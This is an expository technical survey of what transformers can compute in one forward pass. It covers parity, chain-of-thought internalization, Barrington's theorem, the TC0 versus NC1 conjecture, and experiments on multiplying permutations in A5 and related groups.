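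The multiplication experiments suggested that internalization helps training find weights that were already possible for the network. Theorists have proved that it can do this for k-parity.

### Counting and precision

Parity is in TC0, because majority gates can count the 1s, but AC0 circuits of polynomial size cannot compute it. The standard proof fixes most of the input bits at random. A single 0 forces an AND gate to output 0, and a single 1 forces an OR gate to output 1, so most large gates become constant and the rest of the circuit can be rewritten with one level fewer. After a constant number of rounds, the circuit's output depends on only a few of the bits that are still free, but parity depends on all of them, since flipping any bit changes it. Multiplication is also outside AC0, because it can be used to count the 1s and so compute parity.

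Whether one forward pass can compute parity therefore depends on the precision of its numbers. An attention layer that averages over n bits obtains the share of 1s, and the shares for two neighbouring counts differ by only 1/n. Telling them apart takes about log n bits, and being off by one reverses the answer. With logarithmic precision, a transformer of constant depth can get parity right at every length. With a fixed number of bits per value, He and colleagues note, parity is maximally serial, so a forward pass can hardly beat guessing on long random inputs. This needs no unproved assumption. (If k stays fixed as n grows, a lookup table with 2^k rows solves k-parity even in AC0, so the hard case is a k that grows with n.)

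Given enough precision, transformers need very few layers to compute parity. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that one layer is too few and two are enough. To rule out one layer, they counted how many bits of a random input would each change the answer if flipped. For parity, all n bits would, but for any function a one-layer transformer computes, the average is at most √n, up to logarithmic factors. The known two-layer constructions use features that real models lack, such as position vectors that depend on the length of the whole input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also built a four-layer version that avoids these features and uses ordinary softmax attention. Its final position directs nearly all its attention to the position whose number equals the count of 1s. If the string contains 37 1s, for example, it attends to position 37,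 whose position vector encodes that 37 is odd.

### Why training on answers alone fails

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers to compute the parity of a whole string. With 65,536 eight-bit training examples, five runs reached 49.7 to 59.1 percent accuracy on those examples, even though only 256 different eight-bit strings exist. They attribute this to optimization rather than to what the network can express. Training also fails on some products of permutations that a network with suitable weights could compute.

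Parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of the relevant positions does not help predict the answer. Suppose the answer depends on eight positions and a network has found seven of them. On random inputs the eighth bit is 1 half the time, so the parity of the seven matches the answer half the time, which is no better than guessing. Gradient descent improves a network through small changes that each reduce the error, but here finding another correct position does not reduce the error until all eight are found.

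Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain this with a bound from earlier work. If a 1 is written as −1 and a 0 as +1, the parity of a set of bits becomes their product. The products for two different sets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. Now pick the secret set at random from a collection H of possible sets. The variance of the training gradient across the choices is at most about

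$$\frac{F^2}{|H|},\qquad |H|=\binom{n}{k}$$

where F bounds the size of the gradient of the network's output. With 30 bits, 16 of which count, there are about 145 million possible sets, so the part of the gradient that depends on the right one is typically some 12,000 times smaller than F. When k is a fixed fraction of n, this part shrinks exponentially as n grows, and a tiny amount of noise hides it.

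The resulting hardness theorem assumes worst-case noise in the gradients and a learner that sees only averages over the examples. It doesn't cover Gaussian elimination, which combines individual examples and finds the secret set from about n of them in about n³ steps. Kim and Suzuki's lower bound on the number of gradient steps is exponential only when the learner has exponentially many examples. With polynomially many, chance correlations in the data reveal some information, and the bound they could prove is only polynomial. In their experiments, though, training on the final answer alone stalled almost immediately on 64-bit inputs with 32 secret positions and 100,000 examples, and extra layers didn't help.

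### The signal in a written step

Kim and Suzuki's chain of thought first gives the parities of pairs of secret bits, then combines those parities in pairs, and repeats this until it reaches the answer. The steps form a binary tree, with k − 1 written values if the number of secret bits, k, is a power of two.

In the ±1 notation, each written value is the product of the two values below it, so the product of all three is always +1. For a wrong pair, the product is +1 only half the time, so its average over B examples is roughly 1/√B in size. This difference lets training find the two inputs to each step separately. With 30 input bits, there are 435 possible pairs, compared with 145 million sets of 16.

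A network still has to compute a product from attention, which averages. If it splits its attention evenly between two values of ±1, the average is 1 or −1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. Kim and Suzuki follow the attention with a fixed function that maps 1 and −1 to 1, and 0 to −1, which gives the product of the two values. They proved that a one-layer transformer with this function learns every step of the tree in a single gradient update if it is given the correct earlier steps during training. Slightly more than n² examples are enough. The trained model still has to write out the chain to reach an answer.

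### Removing the tree level by level

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a network can keep this advantage after it stops writing the steps. Their network has log₂ k layers, one for each level of the tree above the input bits. Each layer has one attention head, whose weights depend only on position, followed by the same kind of fixed function. The input is the n bits and k − 1 further places for the written values.

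The standard curriculum, from the work on multiplication, removes one token at a time, so it needs k − 1 stages for k secret bits. Huang and colleagues propose Log-ICoT (ICoT stands for implicit chain of thought), which removes a whole level of the tree at once, about half of what remains. For 1,024 secret bits, it has 10 stages instead of 1,023. A zero takes the place of each removed value in the sequence, and zero is neutral when the bits are ±1.

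Take k = 8 and suppose the secret bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The pairs have parities 1, 0, 0, 1, the two groups of four have parities 1, 1, and the answer is 0. With a dash for each place that holds padding, training goes as follows:

| Stage | Chain in the training example | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 1 / 1 1 / 0 | Layer 1 finds the two input bits behind each of the four pair parities |
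| 2 | – – – – / 1 1 / 0 | Layer 2 combines the pair parities, which layer 1 now supplies |
| 3 | – – – – / – – / 0 | Layer 3 combines the two four-bit parities into the answer |

After stage 3, the network receives only the n bits and seven padding positions. In one forward pass, its three layers compute the answer that previously took seven written steps.

The theorem covers the case where k is proportional to n. Each stage takes one gradient step on a fresh batch of B examples, and it is enough that

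$$B\;\ge\; C\,n^{2+\epsilon}\ \text{ per stage},\qquad L=\log_2 k\ \text{ layers and stages}$$

for some constant C and any fixed ε > 0. The total number of examples is B log₂ k, which is polynomial in n. For large n, the finished network's error is then exponentially small in a power of n, with probability close to 1.

The proof works up the tree one layer at a time. In the first stage, the gradient is largest, at about 1/n², for the weights that link each pair parity to its two input bits. With more than n² examples, random correlations stay below that size. Huang and colleagues choose the step size so that rounding every weight to the nearest whole number leaves the two correct weights large and equal and the others at zero. Attention then splits almost evenly between the two correct bits.

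For the later stages, the proof relies on the fixed function being flat at −1, 0 and 1, so small errors in its input produce much smaller errors in its output and don't build up from layer to layer. Finished layers also receive almost no gradient, so rounding returns their weights to their previous values. Training each new layer is therefore nearly the same problem as training the first, with computed parities in place of input bits.

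Untrained layers create another difficulty. They attend evenly to everything, so they average many random bits to roughly 0, which the fixed function turns into −1 at almost every place. This constant would overwhelm the signal for the layers above. Huang and colleagues prevent this with fixed gates that let each layer write only at its own level of the tree. A fixed mask also stops each place from reading values at its own level or higher. The gates and the mask encode the shape of the tree but not the secret positions, which the model still has to learn.

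The experiment used a four-layer network with 30 input bits and 16 secret positions. Each stage ran 500 steps of AdamW on batches of 500 examples instead of a single update. The loss jumped whenever a level disappeared, then fell back to near zero. The final network got all 2,000 held-out examples right. Training used at most a million examples out of about a billion possible inputs, so memorization can't explain the result. In every layer, attention settled on the two correct places for each parity.

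Internalization can therefore make a task learnable when the right weights exist but training on answers alone has little practical chance of finding them. In this network, layers take the place of steps in the chain. Doubling the number of secret bits doubles the length of the chain but adds only one layer. The number of layers still grows with the input, so the theorem doesn't describe a single fixed-depth transformer that handles every length. Two layers are enough to express parity, so the logarithmic depth is a result of learning it this way rather than a requirement of the task.

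Huang and colleagues list several simplifications, including that they train only the attention weights, set everything else by hand, and test only parity. In a language model, someone would have to decide how to divide the chain into stages, since ordinary reasoning has no known tree to follow. The padding also makes the theorem's setting different from the original method, because it gives the network k − 1 extra positions for parallel computation, while the original method shortens the sequence. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, found that two-layer transformers could learn parity with such filler tokens and apparently could not without them.

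### Width in place of depth

Internalization doesn't always need extra layers or padding. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can internalize k-parity when the chain of thought is removed one token at a time during training. The chain gives the parity of the first secret bit, then of the first two, and so on. Once the network can compute the parity of the first three secret bits directly, the next stage trains it to output the parity of the first four. Its current output is wrong exactly when the fourth secret bit is 1, so the errors reveal where that bit is. About n³ examples per stage are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, and the finished network is correct on every input.

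This does not contradict the proof that one layer cannot compute parity, because the proof assumes softmax attention and a feed-forward network of fixed size. Tsilivis and colleagues use unnormalised attention to add up the secret bits, then apply a fixed zigzag function that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. The zigzag needs more bends as k grows, so an ordinary feed-forward network would have to become wider to reproduce it.

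Wide networks also did better in their experiments, which trained transformers to keep a running total modulo a fixed number (parity when that number is 2). For totals modulo 7 over 25 steps, they compared networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers and about the same number of parameters. The shallow, wide networks internalized the steps more often, and the 25-layer networks did poorly despite having enough layers for one per step. "Layers in place of steps" thus accurately describes Huang and colleagues' network, but other networks can do the same work in parallel within a layer.

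Removing the steps in order may not be essential either. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network on 25 bits, 12 of them secret, with a tenth of the answers deliberately wrong. Plain Gaussian elimination fails with that noise, and no efficient algorithm is known for learning noisy parity from answers alone. The network failed without partial parities as hints. It succeeded when the hints were removed stage by stage, and when examples from all the stages were mixed from the start. In both successful cases, the network had access to the partial parities, which contain far more usable information about the secret positions than the answers do.

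In the running-total experiments, the researchers changed how they drew the inputs so that some totals became more likely than others. Transformers that wrote their steps remained accurate. Many internalized networks that were almost perfect on the original inputs did much worse on the new ones, and accuracy on the new inputs fell further as the researchers removed more steps. Extra layers reduced this loss for parity, but for totals modulo 3 and 5 the weakness persisted even in deeper networks.

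## Products of permutations: why fixed depth should fail

A shallow circuit can do multiplication and parity by counting, even though both look serial when a person writes them out. Keeping track of shuffled objects also looks serial, but no one has found a way to do it with a few rounds of counting. A theorem David Barrington proved in 1986 explains why most theorists think no such way exists.

### Cups and chess pieces

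In the shell game, a ball lies under one of several cups, someone swaps the cups in pairs, and a player has to say where the ball ends up. A game with five cups might be written as "swap 2 and 5, swap 1 and 2, swap 1 and 4", where the numbers are positions on the table. A ball that starts at position 5 moves to 2, then to 1, then to 4.

Each swap is a permutation, a rearrangement of the five positions. Several permutations in a row have the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. Mathematicians call the set of all 120 permutations of five objects S5. It is a group, which means that the product of any two members is also a member and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The word problem of a group is to find the product of a sequence of members. Anyone who can solve the word problem of S5 can follow any game with five cups.

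Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, treat state tracking in general as a word problem. Parity is the simplest case, like tracking a light switch when each move either flips it or leaves it alone. Only the number of flips matters, not their order. When the moves are swaps of cups, however, the order can change the result. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves the cup at position 1 to position 3, while the reverse order moves it to position 2.

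Merrill and colleagues also showed that the five-cup game can be encoded in chess. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8, and write each move as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Six black moves swap the pieces on a8 and c8. The first piece moves to a7 and the second to c6, they cross to c7 and a6, and then they move up to c8 and a8. Between these moves, White shuttles a piece between a1 and b1. Similar sequences swap every other pair, so a program that can follow any list of moves can also multiply permutations.

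Standard chess notation gives the type of piece that moves, which may make tracking easier. If a text always names the object that moved and where it went, a reader can locate any object from its last mention. Merrill and colleagues point out that one earlier test of tracking objects in stories is easier than S5 because of its format alone. Video has no such labels, and *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following five or more objects through a clip is at least as hard as the word problem of S5.

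### Where counting is enough

With three cups, counting still works. If the cups sit at the corners of a triangular tray, every rearrangement is a turn of the tray by zero, one or two corners, with or without a flip afterwards. A flip reverses the effect of later turns, so order matters only through the number of flips before each turn. To find the product of a long sequence, we count the flips before each move, give the move's turn a plus sign if that count is even and a minus sign if it is odd, and add the signed turns modulo 3. The sum gives the final turn, and the parity of all the flips determines whether a flip follows it. This takes two rounds of counting for a sequence of any length, so the problem is in TC0, and four cups need only one more round.

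The general test uses commutators. The commutator of two moves a and b is the sequence "do a, do b, undo a, undo b". If the order of a and b doesn't matter, it leaves everything in place. For three cups, every commutator is a pure turn, and since the order of pure turns doesn't matter, a commutator of two commutators does nothing at all. A group is solvable if taking commutators, then commutators among the resulting moves, and so on eventually leaves only the move that does nothing. (The name comes from algebra, where the same property decides whether a formula with roots can solve an equation.)

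The permutations of five cups, S5, fail this test. Their commutators are the 60 permutations that can be made with an even number of swaps, a group called A5. Taking commutators within A5 gives all of A5 again, so repeating the process never produces a smaller group.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that transformers can simulate any finite automaton whose updates contain no non-solvable group, using a number of layers that depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. Their proof breaks the automaton into counters that wrap around and memory cells that a symbol can overwrite. The guaranteed network can be enormously wide, but some automata need much smaller networks. One example tracks the position of someone who walks back and forth in a corridor and stays put when a wall blocks the next step. With one operation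 that standard transformers lack, two layers are enough for a corridor of any length and a walk of any length. They find the last time the walker was at a wall and count the net steps since then.

### Permutations as AND gates

Barrington showed that a sequence of permutations of five cups can imitate a logic circuit. The sequence represents a true condition by moving all five cups around in a cycle, and a false one by returning every cup to where it started.

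Take two such cycles:

$$\alpha: 1\to2\to3\to4\to5\to1,\qquad \beta: 1\to3\to5\to4\to2\to1$$

Four instructions compute "x and y" for two input bits: do α if x is 1, do β if y is 1, undo α if x is 1, and undo β if y is 1.

| x | y | Moves carried out | Effect on the cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 0 | α, undo α | none |
| 0 | 1 | β, undo β | none |
| 1 | 1 | α, β, undo α, undo β | 1→3→2→5→4→1 |

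In the last row, for example, the cup at position 1 goes to 2, back to 1, then to 5 and finally to 3. The commutator of α and β is also a cycle through all five positions, so the output has the same form as the inputs and can be an input to another AND.

Larger conditions work the same way, with each of the four instructions replaced by the whole list for the condition it stands for. If a list produces the wrong cycle, renumbering the positions throughout the list fixes it. Adding a final move that undoes the cycle negates a condition, because the cups then stay put when the condition is true and move when it is false. AND and NOT together give OR, so lists of permutations can simulate any circuit of two-input gates.

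Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth 2 log₂ n becomes a list of at most n⁴ permutations. Any other logarithmic depth also gives a polynomial length. Each permutation in the list depends on a single input bit, so writing out the list takes almost no computation, and most of the computation is in multiplying the permutations. Tracking one cup is enough to determine the answer, because the final cycle moves every cup.

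With three cups, this construction fails at the second level, because an AND of two ANDs leaves every cup in place whether the condition is true or false.

The word problem of S5 is NC1-complete, because it lies in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 reduces to it. It lies in NC1 because a circuit can multiply the permutations in pairs. Barrington's theorem covers all finite non-solvable groups, of which A5 is the smallest. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutations as a model system because any other state-tracking task in NC1 can be converted into tracking permutations of five or more objects.

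### The argument against internalization

Put together with the limit on a single pass, the theorem gives an argument in four steps:

1. Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can reproduce one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision.
2. If such circuits could solve the word problem of S5, they could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1.
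3. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers solves the word problem of S5 at every length.
4. Training, including internalization, only chooses the weights. No training method can therefore produce a model that solves the problem at every length in one pass.

A model that writes the order of the cups after every move doesn't face this limit, so completely internalizing its chain of thought would have to lower its accuracy for some number of moves.

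Merrill and colleagues extended the argument to state-space models, which many people had expected to do better. These networks read a text one token at a time and update a stored vector h by a linear rule,

$$h_i=A_i\,h_{i-1}+B_i\,x_i$$

where x is the input vector and A and B are matrices. This looks like exactly what following cups requires. But in S4, an early model of this type, A is the same at every step, so the effect of many steps is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, a later one, the matrices are diagonal, and multiplying them amounts to multiplying lists of ordinary numbers. Threshold circuits can do both in constant depth, so these models are also confined to TC0.

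The limit disappears with a small change, which is to let A be any matrix that depends on the current token. A can then be the matrix of the current permutation, and a single layer solves the word problem at every length. The depth of the computation now grows at least logarithmically with the input, even when it is run in parallel. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model with 7 billion parameters in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent and can express state tracking. The argument against internalization doesn't apply to such a model.

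### How secure the assumption is

The argument depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1, which *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* still described as a "standard conjecture" in November 2026. No one has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0.

Theorists can prove only far weaker results about threshold circuits. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, found a function that needs nearly n^2.5 gates at depth 2, the first improvement in a decade on a bound of nearly n². Their function comes from a class that allows exponential time and more, and for functions in P the bound they cite is nearly n^1.5. These bounds allow gates with arbitrary weights, whereas Hajnal and colleagues' separation of depth 2 from depth 3 restricts the weights. Even at depth 3, no one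 has strong bounds for unrestricted weights, according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026).

And yet a proof might need only a small quantitative improvement. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks showed in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least about

$$n^{\,1+c^{-d}},\qquad c\approx 2.41$$

wires (connections between gates) to compute parity. For a million bits, that is about 2.7 wires per bit at depth 3 and barely more than one per bit at depth 10. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, records no improvement of the constant as of August 2026. It also explains what an improvement would bring. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that TC0 differs from NC1 if, for every c above 1, some NC1-complete problem needs that many wires at all sufficiently large depths. By an earlier result of Allender and Koucký, it would also be enough to show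 that evaluating logical formulas takes n^1.01 wires at every constant depth.

For products of permutations, such a weak bound would be enough. Suppose circuits of some constant depth could multiply n permutations with n³ wires. A deeper circuit could then cut the sequence into blocks of n^(1/200) permutations, multiply each block with a small copy of the original circuit, and repeat this on the results until a single permutation is left after 200 rounds. Its depth would be 200 times that of the original, which is still constant, but it would need only about n^1.01 wires. So proving that n^1.01 wires are too few at every constant depth would also rule out circuits with n³ wires. The same argument with smaller blocks would rule out any other power of n.

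The usual methods probably can't prove that fixed depth fails. Most lower-bound proofs identify a property that is easy to test, that random functions have, and that functions with small circuits lack. Razborov and Rudich showed that such a property could distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which cryptographers design to be indistinguishable from random. Naor and Reingold found functions in TC0 that appear to be pseudorandom. If they are, no proof of the usual kind can show that a function is outside TC0.

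Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP from November 2026 end in diagonalization, an older technique that should avoid this barrier. But the proofs concern circuits that add and multiply numbers, which could be much weaker than Boolean circuits. Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that the result doesn't even imply the corresponding statement about Boolean circuits, so it leaves open whether TC0 equals NC1.

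Studying transformers directly, without relying on the conjecture, runs into the same obstacle, at least when every position can read the whole input. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, proving limits on what those transformers can compute would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits, which would be a technical breakthrough.

Most theorists still think the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 is probably true. If it were false, constant-depth circuits could simulate every finite automaton, and nobody has found such circuits in forty years of looking. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted another widely believed conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Aaronson responded by lowering a personal estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, then raised it to 96 after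 the VP ≠ VNP result. A surprising algorithm could also refute TC0 ≠ NC1.

One version of the impossibility needs no conjecture. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and bits per value can compute only functions in AC0, which doesn't include parity. If we swap cups 1 and 2 for every 1 in a string and leave them alone for every 0, the two cups end up swapped exactly when the number of 1s is odd. So such a transformer must fail at the five-cup game once the sequence is long enough. But this proof relies only on the model's inability to compute parity, so it would apply equally to a game with two cups.

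### Rare failures

The theorem concerns solutions that are correct on every input, which leaves open whether a circuit could be wrong on just a few unusual sequences. For permutations of five objects, a standard trick closes most of this gap. Disguise a sequence g₁, g₂, g₃, … with random permutations r₁, r₂, r₃, … as follows:

$$g_1r_1,\quad r_1^{-1}g_2r_2,\quad r_2^{-1}g_3r_3,\;\dots$$

The new sequence is completely random, but neighbouring disguises cancel in the product, and undoing the last one gives the original answer. If a circuit gets 60 percent of random sequences right, it gets any particular sequence right under 60 percent of disguises, so a majority vote over enough disguises is right every time. The vote adds only a constant number of levels to the circuit. So if constant-depth circuits can't solve every long sequence, they can't reliably solve random ones either.

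Ordinary chess games and stories aren't random products of permutations, and many of them may lack the structure that makes the five-cup game hard. A model could follow most of them in one pass even if its fixed depth prevents it from solving the five-cup game that way.

### Multiplying in pairs

At any fixed length, suitable weights exist if the network has enough layers, and the number of layers can be much smaller than the number of moves. To multiply eight permutations a to h from left to right takes seven multiplications, each of which needs the result of the one before. But the brackets can go anywhere as long as the order stays the same:

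- Round 1: ab, cd, ef, gh
- Round 2: abcd, efgh
- Round 3: abcdefgh

This also takes seven multiplications, but in three rounds. A million permutations need only twenty.

A network that works in pairs must compute what each pair of permutations does to all five positions, not just the ball's, because in round 1 it combines c and d before it has computed where a and b move the ball. Liu and colleagues used this idea to prove that transformers can simulate any finite automaton on T symbols with a number of layers proportional to log T. Each position in the sequence stores a table of where every state would lead, and attention brings together the tables to combine. For eight permutations, position 8 can first combine its table with the one at position 7, then with the combined table at position 6, and finally with the one at position 4, which by then covers the first four moves. The required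 width grows only as the square of the number of states.

Their construction uses different weights for each input length, and it leaves out the connections that carry each layer's input forward to its output in real transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed both limitations, though they still idealise attention by letting it focus entirely on the best-matching positions. They proved that one fixed set of weights handles every length if the model can repeat a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times (log₂ n rounded up) before nine final layers. Much of the block goes into working out which positions should combine their results in the current round, which involves dividing whole numbers. A network with separate weights for each layer can have that information built in, and then needs only

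$$4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$$

layers for an input of length n. Solving for n gives the longest sequence that a network of a given depth is guaranteed to handle:

| Layers | One move per layer | Merrill and Sabharwal's construction | One round of pairing per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 4,096 |
| 24 | 24 | 16 | about 17 million |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | about 4 billion |
| 48 | 48 | 1,024 | about 280 trillion |
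| 80 | 80 | 262,144 | about 10²⁴ |

Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, but those figures leave out the rounding up. In a shallow network, applying one move per layer does better than their construction because of the construction's overhead. The last column is an idealised case in which a single layer completes a whole round. Merrill and Sabharwal found that the depth required in trained networks also grew roughly as the logarithm of the length.

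None of these numbers is an upper limit on what a network could do. A layer might combine three or four permutations at once, but the width needed rises steeply. A table for multiplying two permutations from S5 has 14,400 entries, and a table for five has about 25 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows as any polynomial in n. Unless TC0 equals NC1, extra width is therefore a very poor substitute for extra layers on this task.

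## Products of permutations: how far trained networks get

Trained transformers can multiply sequences of permutations in one pass, but only up to a certain length. That limit has ranged from about eight permutations to a few hundred, depending on the number of layers and the training. Most measurements use A5, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Guessing gets one A5 product in 60 right, or 1.67 percent, and counting doesn't help.

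### The ceiling of each group

In full, the definition of a task's ceiling by He and colleagues fixes a budget of depth and size:

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s)=\max_{C}\;\Pr_x\big[C(x)=y(x)\big]$$

Here C ranges over threshold circuits with depth at most d and at most n^s gates, x is a random input of length n, and y(x) is the right answer. The values of d and s must be fixed before n, because at any single length a large enough circuit can store the answer to every input, so without a limit on size the ceiling would be 1. A low ceiling therefore means that for every d and s, accuracy is low once n is large enough, and how large depends on d and s.

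He and colleagues place average-case serial tasks between inherently serial tasks, where shallow circuits may fail only on rare inputs, and maximally serial tasks, where they can only guess. On an average-case serial task, every family of shallow circuits gets at least some fixed share of long inputs wrong. The same group can fall into different categories depending on how the sequences are drawn. If nearly all sequences from A5 contain at most three permutations that move anything, a shallow circuit can pick out those permutations and multiply them, so the maximum accuracy is close to 1 even though the task is still inherently serial. If the sequences are completely random, the maximum for A5 drops to 1/60 and the task is maximally serial. For random sequences from S5, a circuit can count the odd permutations to get the parity of the product. That leaves 60 of the 120 candidates, so the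 maximum is 1/60, twice the guessing rate.

He and colleagues describe these ceilings as known, but the values for A5 and S5 depend on the unproved conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. If the two classes were equal, both ceilings would be 1. Their appendix uses a slightly stronger form of the conjecture, in which constant-depth circuits fail at every sufficiently large length. Under the usual form, the same bounds hold at infinitely many lengths.

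The bound for A5 follows from a 2013 theorem by Miles and Viola, and He and colleagues also give their own proof. A majority vote over disguised copies of a sequence can't repair a circuit that is right only 3 percent of the time, because some wrong answer may come up more often. He and colleagues use the whole pattern of answers instead:

1. They disguise the sequence so that the circuit's errors follow the same frequency pattern whatever the original sequence was, and they store that pattern in the new circuit.
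2. They run many disguised copies and look for the product that makes the observed answers fit the stored pattern.
3. Two products could both fit only if multiplying by some permutation left the pattern almost unchanged. In A5, renumbered copies of any one permutation (other than the one that does nothing) generate the whole group, so the pattern would have to be almost flat. A flat pattern means an accuracy of 1/60.

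So if a shallow circuit did noticeably better than 1/60, another shallow circuit could compute every product correctly, which the conjecture rules out. In S5 the third step fails, because a pattern can be uniform on the even permutations and zero on the odd ones.

### Erasing the chain

A model that has written a chain of thought answers in one further pass over the question and the chain. He and colleagues proved that if a shallow procedure replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens or the question repeated, accuracy cannot exceed the task's ceiling. The passes that wrote the original chain no longer affect the answer. The answer depends only on the replacement procedure and one pass over its output, which together still form a shallow circuit because they consist of a constant number of shallow stages.

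A second theorem bounds the model's accuracy when a shallow procedure can imitate its chains. If the procedure's distribution over chains differs from the model's by η on average, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, then the model's accuracy exceeds the ceiling by at most η. Revising a draft a constant number of times therefore doesn't raise the model's accuracy above the ceiling. By the third theorem, a shallow circuit must be able to read the answer from the question and the finished chain, because the model produces the answer in only one pass.

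To test the first theorem, He and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4 and 8 layers from scratch. Each permutation was one token, and the chain gave the running product after every permutation. On A5, the networks reached an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, against 0.0167 for guessing. Networks trained by reinforcement learning, and rewarded for correct final answers on 32 permutations, reached 71 to 80 percent with their chains and under 2 percent without them.

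These results agree with the theorem, but we would see the same results if A5 were not serial. Networks trained with a chain also fell to guessing without it on Z60, the numbers 0 to 59 under addition modulo 60, although one pass is enough for that task. They had learned only to read the answer from the chain. Networks trained without a chain provide better evidence about what one pass can do.

### How the tracked length grows with depth

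He and colleagues trained such networks with hints, giving the correct running product as a target at every position. With only the final answer as a target, training failed even on eight elements of Z60. With all the running products as targets, four-layer networks solved Z60 at length 128, and on parity most runs were almost perfect at lengths up to 256.

On A5, the networks computed the running product accurately only for the early part of the input. He and colleagues measured the tracked prefix, the longest stretch from the start in which accuracy is at least 90 percent at every position. For both two-layer and four-layer networks, the length of this prefix stayed about the same regardless of input length.

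| Layers | Tracked prefix | One permutation per layer | One round of pairing per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | about 30 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | about 110 | 8 | 256 |

The networks handled far more than one permutation per layer, so they were not working through the sequence from left to right. With two and four layers, they even handled more than they could have by combining results in pairs, so some layers must have combined more than two results at once. With eight layers, they handled far fewer than pairing would allow.

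Each doubling of the depth multiplied the prefix by about 3.7, so the prefix grew roughly as the depth to the power of 1.9. Pairing predicts exponential growth, with the same factor for every added layer, but the factor fell from about 1.9 per layer between two and four layers to about 1.4 between four and eight. Three points are too few to tell whether the growth is polynomial or exponential, and the third is doubtful. He and colleagues limited the comparison to inputs of at most 128 elements, because at 256 their training budget was too small even for Z60. An eight-layer network's prefix therefore couldn't be much longer than 110.

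Merrill and Sabharwal have more points. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million A5 sequences of up to 1,024 elements, and for each depth they recorded the longest length n that the best run handled with 95 percent accuracy. With a width of 512, the results lay close to the line

$$\text{layers}=4.8\,\log_2 n-15.8$$

Doubling the length takes about five more layers, so the length a network can handle grows exponentially with depth, as expected from pairing, but much more slowly than if each layer completed one round of pairing. By this formula, 8 layers handle about 31 elements and 24 layers handle about 310.

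Extra width helped much less than extra depth. In six-layer networks, each doubling of the width added about seven elements. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need vectors with more than 800,000 entries to handle 100 elements. The depth formula gives about 16 layers for 100 elements at a width of 512.

The two studies disagree about absolute lengths. He and colleagues measured 110 elements at eight layers and the same width, more than three times what Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives, although He and colleagues' networks were trained on only about 2.6 million sequences at length 128. Merrill and Sabharwal's stricter accuracy threshold explains at most part of the difference. Training must also affect the length a network reaches, so none of these lengths is the most that a network of that depth can handle.

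*Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) also reports that transformers with one to eight layers follow a logarithmic depth bound on A5. Deeper networks were hard to train on this task, and some did worse than shallower ones. The plotted trend leaves out networks with more than four layers that did no better than shallower ones, so it shows what deeper networks can reach when training succeeds.

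### Failures that depth doesn't explain

Some of the failures in these experiments occurred on tasks that one pass can solve. The clearest example is A4 × Z5, which also has 60 elements, each combining an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5. This group is solvable, so its ceiling is 1 without assuming any conjecture.

There is a shallow method much like the one for three cups. Every even permutation of four objects has a component that adds up modulo 3, whatever the order. The first round of counting finds these totals and the totals modulo 5, which narrows the product to four candidates. Two parities determine which candidate is right, and a second round can compute them using the modulo-3 total before each element.

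The four-layer networks of He and colleagues learned the first round but not the second. At 64 and 128 elements, they picked the right group of four at least 99.9 percent of the time, but the right product only 25 percent of the time.

| Group | Guessing | Counting, then guessing | Ceiling | Trained in one pass, 128 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
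| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 (if TC0 ≠ NC1) | 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 (if TC0 ≠ NC1) | 1/60 |

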